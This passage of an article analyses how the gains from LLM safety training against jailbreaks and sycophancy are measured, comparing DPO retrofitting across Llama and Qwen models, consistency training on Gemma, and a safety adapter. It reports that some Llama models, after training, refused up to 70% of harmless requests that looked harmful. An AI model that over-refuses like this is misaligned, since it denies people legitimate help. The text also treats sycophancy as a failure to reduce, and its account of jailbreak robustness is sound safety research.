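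The evidence from WildJailbreak is fairly weak as well. If we treat the responses as independent, the eight-point difference in gains has a standard error of about five points. The 8B model also comes from a different family, so its results can't isolate the effect of size. These three models show diminishing returns in the number of failures that training prevented, but there is little sign that the larger models responded less to it.

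### Does the model family matter more than size?

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, applied DPO to four instruction-tuned models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained each model on safe answers paired with unsafe answers that the model itself had given. They then tested the models on topics and attack styles that did not appear in training.

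Before fine-tuning, the large models were safer than the small ones on the two hardest tests, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than size during training. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B after 1,000 training examples. Because the smaller model started out less safe, it gained more than the larger one on any scale that preserves order.

The comparison between the two Llama models is less straightforward. The table shows their failure rates on the study's four tests.

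| Test | Llama 8B, before and after | Llama 70B, before and after | Raw gain, 8B and 70B (points) | Rise in logit, 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 34.7% to 3.8% | 27.4% to 0.9% | 30.9 and 26.5 | 2.60 and 3.73 |
| ALERT, basic | 44.6% to 3.8% | 32.0% to 0.6% | 40.8 and 31.4 | 3.01 and 4.36 |
| DELPHI | 16.0% to 2.5% | 17.0% to 0.7% | 13.5 and 16.3 | 2.01 and 3.37 |
| ALERT, adversarial | 3.9% to 1.4% | 8.4% to 0.5% | 2.5 and 7.9 | 1.05 and 2.90 |

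On Egida and the basic version of ALERT, the small model gained more in points and the large model gained more in logits. The large model was safer before and after training, so another scale could make their gains equal. On the other two tests, the large model started less safe than the small one and ended safer, so it gained more on every scale. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues pay less attention to these two tests because they are close to saturation, but here they are better evidence of which model responded more strongly.

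Size may not have caused the stronger response, since the large models were also trained with a learning rate ten times as high and batches eight times as large. Comparing the two families at similar sizes avoids this problem, because the 7B and 8B models shared one set of training settings and the 70B and 72B models shared the other.

The Llama models may also have responded partly by refusing more requests of every kind. After nearly 4,000 examples, Llama-3.1-70B refused over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 35% of one set of such requests and 70% of a harder set. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples.

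The most successful attack styles also differed from model to model, even within a family. Measuring how much this matters would require results for each prompt on each model, which the overall failure rates don't provide.

### When a method has its own ceiling

Some safety training cannot raise a model's score to 100%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as they would if the cue were absent. The cue might be a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In the main version of the method, the model first answers the question without the suggestion and is then trained to give the same answer when the suggestion is included.

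The method mostly spreads good behaviour that a model already has, so the model's existing behaviour limits how much it can improve. To estimate the benefit of perfect consistency, the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's internal activity on the misleading prompt with its activity on the plain one. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Some of the remaining errors were on questions it couldn't answer correctly anyway.

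Suppose training brings this model to 80%. It has gained 61% of its headroom if the limit is 100%, but 84% if the limit is 86%. A model that knows more answers would have a higher limit and could gain more from the same method. None of the four measures of gain allows for this unless the researcher also tests each model without the misleading cue.

Irpan and colleagues also compared several methods on the same starting models, which avoids much of the scale problem because all the methods start from the same rate. DPO was extremely effective against sycophancy on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but did worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who chose a method by testing it on a small model could pick the wrong one for a large model. Measuring the gains on another scale would not prevent this mistake.

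An average across models can hide this kind of failure. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter that lowered the average attack success rate across five model families from 39.9% to 28.4%. The average would be the same if the rate fell by 11.5 points in every family, or by 57.5 points in one family and not at all in the other four. Someone who wants to use the adapter on a sixth family needs the starting rate and the result for each family.
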